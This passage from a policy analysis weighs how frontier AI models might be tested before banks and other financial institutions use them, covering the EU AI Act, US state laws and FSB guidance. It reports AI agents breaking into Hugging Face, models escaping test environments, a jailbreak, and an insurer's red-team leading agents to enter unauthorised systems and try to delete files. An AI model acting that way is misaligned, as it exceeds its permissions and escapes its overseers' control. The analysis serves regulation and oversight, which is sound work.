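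The policy could still fail if evaluations cannot identify the dangerous models. Specialists were fairly confident in 2024 that evaluations could help. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, and agreement reached 91% for reporting of safety incidents. These opinions were about much weaker models than today's, and experts who consider an audit useful do not necessarily think an official should be able to refuse a release.

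### Who wants a universal requirement

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, makes the plainest proposal. It calls for a law that would define frontier models by training volume and capability. An independent reviewer would decide whether each model was safe to release, and any that failed would stay off the market. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

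Sexton's main evidence is the treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the voluntary order, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, the government acted without a systematic evaluation, after another company discovered a jailbreak (a way around the model's guardrails) and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton believes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, yet the government treated it very differently. He concludes that Washington already has a veto over releases, and that a statute would make its use fairer and more predictable.

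Someone who prefers voluntary testing could accept this whole account and still ask Congress to remove the veto. Sexton would have to respond by arguing that the models are dangerous, and he concedes that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical, though the models' capabilities, especially in cyber, are real.

He also describes the drawbacks of his proposal. CAISI could review the models, but developers release them every few months and a government agency can take years to act. The White House could also put pressure on it. Licensed private auditors might be better protected from politics, but the laboratories would pay them, and the auditors would find it harder to obtain classified information. He wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year under either arrangement. It now has $15 million, which he considers too little to assess models systematically.

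An essay in Just Security proposes letting regulators pause a deployment when a model's capabilities cross a threshold set in advance. It suggests the threshold could follow the definition in California law, which refers to 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The regulator would step in only when the developer wanted to make a model broadly available, so training and research would be unaffected. But the essay also suggests that governments could license large training runs and make access to computing power depend on a risk assessment. That would involve the regulator long before release and cost developers much more.

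Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also wants independent oversight before deployment, but it would choose which developers to review based on their spending or revenue. In a letter to President Trump on 11 May, it proposed covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. It argues that a system's abilities now come partly from the software and computing power around the model, so a threshold based on the model alone soon goes out of date. The group also asked for recusal rules, so that an agency in a legal or contract dispute with a developer would not review that developer's model.

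The letter proposed ways to enforce this without waiting for Congress. One was to award federal contracts only to developers that had completed the evaluation and received a "greenlight for release". This would bind companies that want to sell to the government, but a developer with no federal business could ignore it. The group therefore also asked for a statute, with an office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties. Members of Congress had introduced bills on the subject by the summer, but none of these proposals was law.

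### Medicines, aircraft and bank stress tests

Supporters often say that AI would merely join a long list of products that officials check before sale. Sexton lists cars, medicines and nuclear technology, but cars do not fit very well. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of them later and can order a recall. Car regulation is therefore a precedent for placing a legal duty on the manufacturer, but a poor one for requiring official approval.

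Drug approval is a better precedent. A drug company runs trials at its own expense and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse to approve the drug. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, so doubt counts against approval. As with AI, the seller knows far more about the product than the buyer does, and a mistake can hurt many people before anybody notices.

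However, a drug is a fixed substance that a company tests against a named disease. If it helps a few thousand patients in a trial, it will probably help similar patients elsewhere. A frontier model has no single purpose, its developer may change it within weeks, and it can do more when a user connects it to other software. Unlike a drug, it also faces people trying to make it fail. A criminal may try thousands of prompts to find one that gets past its safeguards, and such a prompt may exist even if a large sample of the model's answers is harmless. If approval took as long as it usually does for drugs, banks would also be left with models several generations old.

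Aircraft manufacturers have to show that a complicated machine is safe before it carries passengers, who cannot judge its safety themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply the safety case, used in aviation and energy, to AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An AI developer might claim that an outsider could not use its model to redirect a bank's payments. The developer would cite its own attempts to make the model redirect payments, and state its assumption that an employee approves every transfer. If a bank removed that approval, it would know that the claim no longer held.

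AI regulators could adopt aviation's certification method more easily than they could have the same confidence in it. Aviation engineers understand the physics of their machines and have decades of records on how often parts fail. Nobody has such records for a model that is a few months old. Aviation regulators certify an engine and then separately certify the aircraft that carries it. Following that precedent would mean assessing a bank's finished system as well as the model.

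Some precedents suggest that requiring approval only before release is too late. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, which need approval before they start. He thought regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs likewise, and then decide on deployment after independent tests. His argument gained some support in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A power to refuse release would not have prevented this. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already called checks before release "necessary but insufficient" after unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, and it wanted developers to report incidents whether or not a model was on sale.

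Just Security compares evaluations of frontier models to bank stress tests. The US Federal Reserve sets out a hypothetical severe recession and calculates how much each large bank would lose. The result helps set how much capital the bank must hold, and a bank with too little capital faces limits on its dividends. An evaluation of a frontier model also tests it under bad conditions that have not happened yet, and an official could likewise choose those conditions and attach a consequence to the result.

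But supervisors stress-test banks that are already open, and do so repeatedly. A poor result does not close the bank. Supervisors can express it as an amount of money, and the bank can make up the shortfall by keeping more of its profit. A developer cannot make up for a model that can break into payment systems by setting money aside. Supervisors also have long records of how loans and securities behave in a recession, which help them judge whether their scenario is realistic. The stress test is therefore a good precedent for repeated official tests with known consequences, but it offers little guidance on when to refuse a release. A decision on whether to let a new bank open would be a closer parallel.

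### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union already imposes binding duties on the provider of every model that it classifies as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required the provider, usually the developer, to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

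The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, whose safety chapter CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, shows how a developer that has signed the code brings a new model to market:

1. It writes a safety framework with its own risk levels and the safeguards that each level calls for. It must complete this at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
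2. It identifies the model's risks. It always has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must look for others as well, and the code's examples include risks to critical sectors and to economic security. A financial crisis is not one of the four.
3. It tests the model. The testers have to be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and they have to allow for a model that hides what it can do.
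4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, by criteria that it has set itself and with a margin for error. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead.
5. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full version up to 15 business days later, provided the developer sends an interim report with its justification. The AI Office may therefore receive the complete results three weeks after banks have started to use the model. The process does not require an official to approve the release.

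The code requires developers to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one that has already been through the process, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. But the developer chooses the evaluator and makes the decision.

This still goes beyond a duty to test and report. A signatory that judged a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway would break the code, and Article 55 itself requires developers to reduce systemic risks. But according to Just Security, neither the Act nor the code specifies how far developers must reduce these risks. A developer with a high tolerance for risk can therefore set lenient criteria and meet them.

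Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. According to the code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed the code. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

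The Act also shows how hard it is to write a rule for "every frontier model". The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In a statement published with the code, they warned that the Act's training-compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. They also recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. If officials had to test each of those models, they would need far more staff than that.

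### What the Commission can do, and has done

For a year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and evaluate a model itself. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can do so even before release, though the Act does not make a developer wait for an evaluation. Article 92, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows independent experts to take part in evaluations and the AI Office to discuss a company's internal tests with the company before requesting access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

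The Commission can also act against the model. Asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU can therefore halt a model, though nobody needs its permission beforehand. For a bank that has built a model into its operations, a recall may be more disruptive than a refusal before the sale would have been.

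So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set dealt with security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Each request must include a warning that the company may be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation.

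On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she described information requests as the usual first step and said that investigations were possible. Later that month, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) noted that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

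It is too early to tell whether the European rules make models safer. The duties already applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which suggests that a legal duty alone is not enough. But the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the attack does not show what an enforceable duty would achieve.

### What American states require

California came close to enacting a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut a model down, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages if a model caused catastrophic harm. Critics said that training computation was a poor measure of danger and that the shutdown rule would discourage open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

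He signed a milder bill, SB 53, the following year. New York based its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the Californian law. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model.

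| Law | Who tests | Who checks | From when | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it follows the code | The AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, but no prior approval is necessary |
| California SB 53 | The developer, by its own published framework | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties | January 2026 | No |
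| New York RAISE Act | The developer, by its own published framework | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | January 2027 | No |

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators removed this prohibition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The resulting law is still stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe their safety measures "in detail".

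As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify models whose developers applied. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a reason to accept outside checks, but they could still have released a model without a certificate.

These state laws offer limited protection against a financial crisis. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in property damage but excludes losses in the value of shares, so a stock market crash alone would not count. The state's choice of supervisor may matter more to banks. From January, part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will receive developers' incident reports. The department could use these reports to warn a bank about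 a model, if it knows the bank is using that model.

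## The case for regulating the financial institution instead

Some people would make each financial institution responsible for testing the AI it uses, rather than regulate the sale of models by developers. The supervisors who would oversee this testing can already inspect institutions and penalise them.

### Why the duty might belong with the bank

A bank might use the same model to summarise meetings and to prepare payments. A mistake in a summary wastes some of an employee's time, but a mistake in a payment may send money to a stranger. The developer cannot know everything its customers will do with the model. The bank decides what data the model can read, which systems it can operate and whether a person checks its work, so the bank is best placed to test the arrangement that could cause a loss.

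Supporters add that this approach needs little new law. A supervisor can already examine a bank's systems, order the bank to fix them and restrict its business if it refuses. These powers cover any AI the bank runs, whatever the size of the model and however the bank obtained it. Lawmakers would not have to define "frontier" or decide who "offers" a model that reaches the bank inside a vendor's software.

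The argument is weaker for dangers that come with the model itself. If a planted sentence in an email can take control of a model, every bank that lets the model read email has the same weakness, and each has to find it separately. Legal power over a bank also doesn't give a supervisor's examiners the skill to judge a test of an AI agent.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, largely takes this approach. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the guidance creates no new regulatory expectations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the guidance covers AI that a firm builds, buys or receives inside another system, and that the firm remains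 responsible for managing the risks of each use.

### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is the main international advice to institutions. The FSB published a draft for consultation on 10 June and the final version on 15 October.

The FSB cannot make law, and it presents the practices as a flexible framework rather than a binding international standard, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). They would become mandatory only if a national authority wrote them into its own rules. Even without such rules, they may have some effect. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a legal commentary on the draft, predicted that they would influence supervisors.

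Four of the twelve practices concern the institution as a whole:

- The board and senior managers make sure that the use of AI fits the institution's strategy and the risk it is willing to take.
- The institution decides who is responsible for what.
- It includes AI in its ordinary risk management and keeps records of where it uses AI.
- It revises these arrangements as the technology changes.

The other eight concern individual uses of AI, from the first idea to retirement:

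- The institution assesses how important and how risky each use is.
- It chooses a model or system that suits the task.
- It keeps the data accurate, complete and secure.
- It works out how far it can explain the system's results, and adds controls where it cannot.
- It tests and monitors performance.
- It arranges human oversight.
- It manages cyber risks that involve AI.
- It manages its dependence on outside suppliers.

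The FSB expects more from large, complex institutions and from AI in critical functions. A clearing house using an AI agent to manage collateral would therefore need stronger controls than a small lender using one to sort incoming mail.

### Testing a use before and after it starts

In the June draft, the FSB described testing as a process that begins during design and continues for as long as the institution uses the system. The institution preferably decides what counts as acceptable before it sees any results, so that it cannot relax the standard afterwards. It then measures accuracy (how close the outputs come to the right answer), robustness (how well the system handles unfamiliar conditions) and stability (whether the same question gets the same answer on different days). Testers also use extreme inputs to find the point at which performance breaks down.

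In one of the draft's case studies, such a test led a large international bank to postpone a machine-learning model it had built for its trading business. The bank had expected the model to outperform its existing one, which did not use AI, but the new model did not do so consistently. Its training data also turned out to be unrepresentative of the data it would process in use, and the bank kept the old model.

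Generative AI is harder to test because many different answers may be acceptable and a small change in wording can change the output a great deal. The draft therefore suggested that specialists judge the results. With an agent, the institution has to check the steps as well as the outcome, since an agent can complete its task by reading files it should not have opened. The FSB called the assessment of agents "a live area of research", so it was asking banks to assess agents before researchers had settled how to do it.

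After launch, the institution repeats its earlier tests, tests the system on new data and assigns staff to try to break it. If the results are poor, it can rebuild the system, retire it or confine it to less risky work. The final version still ties the amount of testing and monitoring to the importance and risk of each use, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

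The final version also includes the case of a large life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they were not authorised to use, as DIGIT reports. One agent tried to delete data files. The case shows what a bank or insurer can learn from its own testing, because the result depended on which systems and files the agents could reach. It also supports testing models before sale, because the agents' susceptibility to manipulation may have come partly from the underlying model.

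### When an agent needs a person's approval

The FSB made its most visible changes to the advice on agents. The June draft listed several forms of oversight, from human approval of every decision to a "kill switch" that stops the system. For agents that handle money, it mentioned having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, and having a person make payments instead of giving the agent direct access to the payment system.

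In the final version, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The draft had already mentioned approval at "appropriate checkpoints", but the final version makes it much more prominent. The FSB leaves the specific limits to the bank, which might, for example, let an agent pay a known supplier up to €5,000, require approval for a larger sum or a new account, and forbid the agent to change the limit.

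The FSB also withdrew a suggestion that institutions treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a passage saying that agents' abilities can also change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A manager who has watched an employee handle a hundred payments well can reasonably trust that person with a slightly unusual one, but an agent with the same record may fail on it in a way no employee would.

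Approval protects a bank only if the person giving it has time to think and the authority to refuse. Under the June draft, institutions should investigate staff who approve everything an agent recommends. Banks are starting to use AI to oversee AI agents. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), which represent large American banks and foreign banks with American operations, told the FSB in July that firms had found such oversight more accurate than human oversight in some contexts. But an AI overseer that runs on the same model as the agent may share the flaws it is supposed to catch.

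### Suppliers and the limits of the practices

An institution that buys AI from outside remains responsible for it. The June draft advised institutions to investigate a supplier before signing, and to put rights to information, access and audit in the contract, along with plans for disruption and termination. Institutions can also use the developer's published model card. But the FSB conceded that model cards generally do not address finance and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a particular firm's systems.

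If a supplier tells an institution too little, the institution can test more before launch, start with low-risk work or ask for an indemnity. If none of this reduces the risk enough, it may decide not to use the product. In its consultation draft, the FSB also told institutions to record their dependence on each AI supplier and prepare an alternative for important uses, such as doing the work by hand. It revised its treatment of suppliers after the consultation, but the final practice still covers performance, transparency, data quality, concentration and business continuity.

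According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the practices in its draft to address the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, separately called on authorities to support the safe release of models, in a letter that the FSB (2026) summarised. The FSB, which wrote the leading guide for banks, therefore does not seem to regard good practice at banks as a complete substitute for care by developers and governments.

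### The gap in American model risk guidance

American supervisors have expected banks to test their models since long before generative AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, joint guidance on model risk management. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

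Under that guidance, a bank examined a model's theory and data, monitored whether it still worked as conditions changed, and compared its estimates with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank could see the error and correct it. People who had not built the model had to be able to challenge it and have enough authority to get it changed.

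The guidance also covered models that banks bought. If a vendor refused to reveal its code, a bank could rely more on changing the inputs to see how the results changed, and on comparing the results with those of other models. Banks therefore have some experience testing models whose code they cannot see.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance with what the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as a risk-based approach. The new version generally applies to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, which include all eight American banks on the FSB's list. It still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. But it excludes frontier models, because the OCC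 states on its page that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and "not within the scope of this guidance".

The old method fits these systems badly because a language model that drafts a reply to a customer does not produce an estimate that the bank can later compare with the facts. The Bank Policy Institute had complained in October 2025 that traditional validation techniques were ill-suited to generative AI and agents. The exclusion keeps examiners from applying a test designed for credit models to these systems, but the agencies did not provide another test.

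Banks still have to manage the risk from tools outside the guidance's scope. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes the guidance's next sentence, which states that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on those tools. An opinion article in American Banker criticized this for leaving bankers to sort out the problem themselves.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding. According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the FDIC said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) says that supervisors will criticize a bank when its poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a violation of law. Supervisors can therefore still act against a bank whose AI endangers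 it, but the bank has no agreed test to pass beforehand.

Supervisors have the power to take on the job, but in the United States they have not yet said how a bank should test a frontier model, which weakens the claim that they are ready. Supporters can reply that agencies can revise guidance faster than Congress can pass a law. In April the agencies said they would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but when the banking associations wrote to the FSB in July, they still described that request as planned.

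### Duties in Europe and guidance in Singapore

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers, clearing houses and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information technology in general, so a model that a bank rents over the internet would normally fall under it as a technology service.

Most firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors select some firms for a tougher test, usually every three years, in which testers imitate real attacks on live systems. Firms must also report major incidents and keep a register of their technology contracts. If a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, and the firm must have a plan for leaving the supplier. The firm remains fully responsible even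 for what it outsources. European authorities can also oversee the most important suppliers directly.

DORA is thus much closer than anything in the American guidance to a binding version of the FSB's advice on suppliers. But its tests concern security and continuity, so a model could pass them and still give a bank's treasurer a confident, wrong answer about how much cash the bank needs.

In July 2026 the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, wrote to banks about AI. The letter does not make new law, but the ECB can enforce the duties that DORA places on the banks that received it.

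Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, involved suppliers early. In 2023 it launched Project MindForge with a group that included large banks, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The group drew up a framework for the risks of generative AI under seven headings, including accountability, stability, explainability and cyber security. It later worked on a handbook to help institutions put AI risk management into practice.

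In November 2025 the authority also proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. Failing to follow guidelines in Singapore carries no penalty in itself, but the authority can consider it when assessing a firm's risk. American supervisors excluded the newest systems because they were changing fast, while Singapore's proposal covered them with broad principles. Such principles will probably stay useful longer than a detailed test, but they give a bank less certainty that it has done enough.

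### Why the banks object to rules for banks alone

In their response to the FSB, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers welcomed the draft but argued against strict requirements that apply only to banks. They said systemic risks from AI are "just as likely to arise in non-banking areas of the economy". They argued that if regulators believe intervention works, they should extend it to critical infrastructure generally.

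The associations gave two main reasons. If a bank has to document and justify every use of AI while a lender without a banking licence does not, business may move to the lender, where supervisors see less. Banks may also adopt useful tools too slowly. The associations cited Mythos as a reason for speed, since banks need AI to defend themselves against attackers who have it. According to PYMNTS, the final practices similarly list a reduced ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI. GFMA, another industry body, asked the FSB in its *Response to Consultation* to keep its approach proportionate and based on principles.

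The associations represent firms that would bear the cost of stricter rules, but their point about infrastructure does not depend on that interest. If a faulty agent brought down a power grid or telephone network, banks would stop too, and no bank supervisor could have prevented it. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to wait. Supervisors single out the largest banks because their failure would do so much damage, so banks could merit special rules even if AI accidents were equally likely everywhere. A country that already supervises its banks can start with them while it decides what to do about electricity.

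The associations also asked regulators to distinguish between what a developer can control and what its customer can. They cited a Colorado law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires developers of covered systems to give customers technical documentation, including known limitations and the kinds of data used in training. Customers, in turn, have duties towards the people affected by the decisions. Although the associations wrote their letter to limit the burden on banks, this example supports placing some legal duty on developers.

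### Testing a model that the bank only rents

Critics of this approach object that a bank usually cannot examine the weights, the training data or the developer's internal test logs for the model it rents, and has no version of the model with the safeguards switched off. If the developer updates the model, the bank's earlier results may no longer apply. Dozens of banks would also run much the same tests on the same product.

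The banking associations largely agree. They asked supervisors to recognise that banks have limited ability to investigate and monitor AI vendors, because there are few providers and AI is increasingly embedded in products from suppliers' own suppliers. Supporters of regulating the bank therefore need to explain how this would work even when the bank has little leverage over its vendors.

A bank can use its contract with a developer to demand test results, notice before an update, continued access to the old version for a period, and a right to audit. In the EU, DORA requires some of these terms, which helps small banks because the developer cannot refuse them and keep the business. American banks have to negotiate most of them, and JPMorgan will get better terms than a regional bank. A right to audit is also of little use to a bank without staff who can audit a frontier model.

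Banks can also share the work. Suppose that testing the underlying model costs *M*, and that testing one bank's finished system costs *S*. If *n* banks do everything separately, they spend

$$n(M + S)$$

in total, but if they test the model once together, they spend

$$M + nS$$

If *M* cost $3 million and *S* cost $1 million, both hypothetical figures, the 29 banks on the FSB's list would spend a total of $116 million acting separately, or $32 million if they shared a single *M*.

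Repeated tests have some value, however. If each of the 29 banks had an independent 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 95%. Banks that missed the flaw would benefit only if a bank that found it told them. In practice the chances would not be independent, because banks with the same limited access would probably try similar things and miss the same flaws. A joint test with better access could find more flaws for less money.

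Some arrangements for shared work already exist. The FSB's June draft mentioned audits that several institutions commission together, and DORA allows a pooled attack exercise on a common supplier in some circumstances. In Britain, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership of firms and authorities, keeps a library of test scenarios. Its 2026 edition includes an attacker who uses generative AI and agents to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and then steal data or make unauthorised transactions. Such scenarios help firms rehearse an attack, but firms would still need the developer's cooperation to learn how a supplier's model behaves without its safeguards.

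The best reply to the objection is that a bank can limit what a model can do without understanding the model. In one of the draft's examples, an institution pairs an agent with a language model for operational tasks. It keeps the agent out of financial transactions until its own reviewers have tried to persuade the agent to exceed its limits. The institution can do this without access to the model's weights. If the model turns out to be easier to manipulate than the developer claimed, the agent still cannot move money.

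Limits of this kind reduce the benefit to the bank, since an agent that cannot handle payments saves less work in a payments department. They also work only if the bank's software can contain the model, which is harder to guarantee when the model is very good at finding software flaws. The bank can decline to buy such a model, and the FSB's draft explicitly allows this. But a bank that declines protects only itself, and it gives up the tool while its competitors, and perhaps its attackers, keep using it.

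## The case for a binding test of models offered to systemically important institutions

A narrow rule would bar developers from supplying a frontier model to a listed bank, clearing house or payment system until the model had passed a required evaluation. Developers could still sell to most customers as soon as they liked, so hospitals and software companies would not have to wait, as they would under a law that held back every frontier model. The rule would also cover every listed institution, whereas a bank that turns down a dangerous model protects only itself.

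Suppose a developer releases a model to the public in April. A law firm can use it the same day, while evaluators test it for the listed institutions. If the model passes in May, JPMorgan can connect it to the bank's systems. If it fails, the developer can fix the problem and resubmit it, or do without those customers. Banks also get models through cloud providers, vendors' software and downloadable weights, so the law would probably also need to bar the listed institutions from using an untested frontier model, whatever its source. Supervisors could enforce that ban even if the developer were in a country that ignored the rule.

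The US government has bought cloud services on similar terms since 2011. Under its FedRAMP programme, a provider may sell freely to private customers but needs a security authorisation before federal agencies use its service for their data. One agency can reuse another's authorisation. FedRAMP sets conditions on the government's own purchases, so a rule for purchases by private banks would need a firmer legal basis.

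No jurisdiction has adopted a rule requiring frontier models to be tested before they are offered to systemically important financial institutions. The closest published proposals each lack an important part of such a rule. Some cover every model, some cover only a bank's own systems, and one deals with models that laboratories use internally.

### Why start with these institutions

Governments already support the largest financial institutions. They insure deposits, central banks lend in a panic, and in 2008 taxpayers rescued banks whose failure would have done too much damage. A large bank that adopts a risky AI system therefore keeps the profit if the system works, while the public may bear part of the loss if it fails. This gives the state a reason to intervene regardless of how dangerous AI is elsewhere in the economy.

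By itself, this argument only supports strict rules for the bank. To justify regulating the developer, supporters point to the small number of suppliers. If many institutions use the same model, a single evaluation could find a flaw that affects all of them. An evaluator with legal powers could also demand access that a customer cannot get.

The value of that access appears in a formula from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which adapts post-2008 banking rules to AI laboratories. Mehta adds up the hours that experts spend attacking a model, but gives less weight to hours from testers with weak access or little independence:

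$$\text{CRTH} = \sum_i h_i \, \iota_i \, \alpha_i$$

CRTH stands for cumulative red-team hours. For each evaluator *i*, *h* is the number of hours, *ι* is a weight of up to 1 for independence, and *α* is a weight for access, which is 1 for full access to the model's weights and internals and 0.2 for ordinary use through an API. If each of the 29 banks on the FSB's list spent 100 hours testing a model through the API, their 2,900 hours would give a score of 580, assuming full independence. One fully independent team with full access would reach the same score in 580 hours. Mehta would reduce the banks' score further if they kept trying the same attacks.

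Mehta calls these access weights illustrative placeholders, so the fivefold difference is an assumption. The formula also measures only how hard people have tested the model. A central evaluation could replace 29 weak examinations of the same model, but each bank would still have to test its own system.

Supporters also expect a limited rule to be easier to enact and staff. A developer with no large financial customers would have little reason to oppose it, and small companies could stay out of the process until they wanted to sell to a listed institution. But the rule may not need many fewer staff, because most leading developers want big banks as customers, and evaluators might have to test nearly as many models as under a universal rule. The narrower rule mainly limits the effect of delays, since a late evaluation would hold up a few dozen institutions instead of everyone.

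The drawback of a binding test is that systemically important institutions would get the model last, possibly after criminals. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting a bank's security team use an untested model to look for flaws in a copy of the bank's software that is disconnected from live systems. The exception would have to be narrow, because models that are good at finding flaws are also the most likely to escape from a badly built test environment.

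The condition would also have to be predictable. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, August 2026) warned that customers might keep American models out of critical workflows if the government could restrict access without notice, under unpublished requirements. The letter concerned the executive branch's use of powers such as export controls, but a bank would have the same worry if its supplier could lose approval overnight. Published criteria and a notice period would help, though a supervisor would still need a way to act quickly against a serious flaw.

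### Who has proposed something similar

Twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to the leaders of Congress on 24 September 2026 that unchecked AI development was a potential threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). They relied heavily on the attack on Hugging Face to make their case. *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement from Oregon's Department of Justice, adds that OpenAI knew what its agents could do but did not monitor or stop them.

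The attorneys general want the federal government to oversee model testing and safety standards, with safety specialists doing the work using uniform benchmarks, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026). They also want public findings after incidents, and people inside each company who can make critical decisions without pressure to maximise profit. Infobae's list of requests includes neither a test that a model must pass before deployment nor a separate rule for banks. The attorneys general therefore seem closer to supporters of federal oversight of all frontier models, even though they named the financial system among their reasons.

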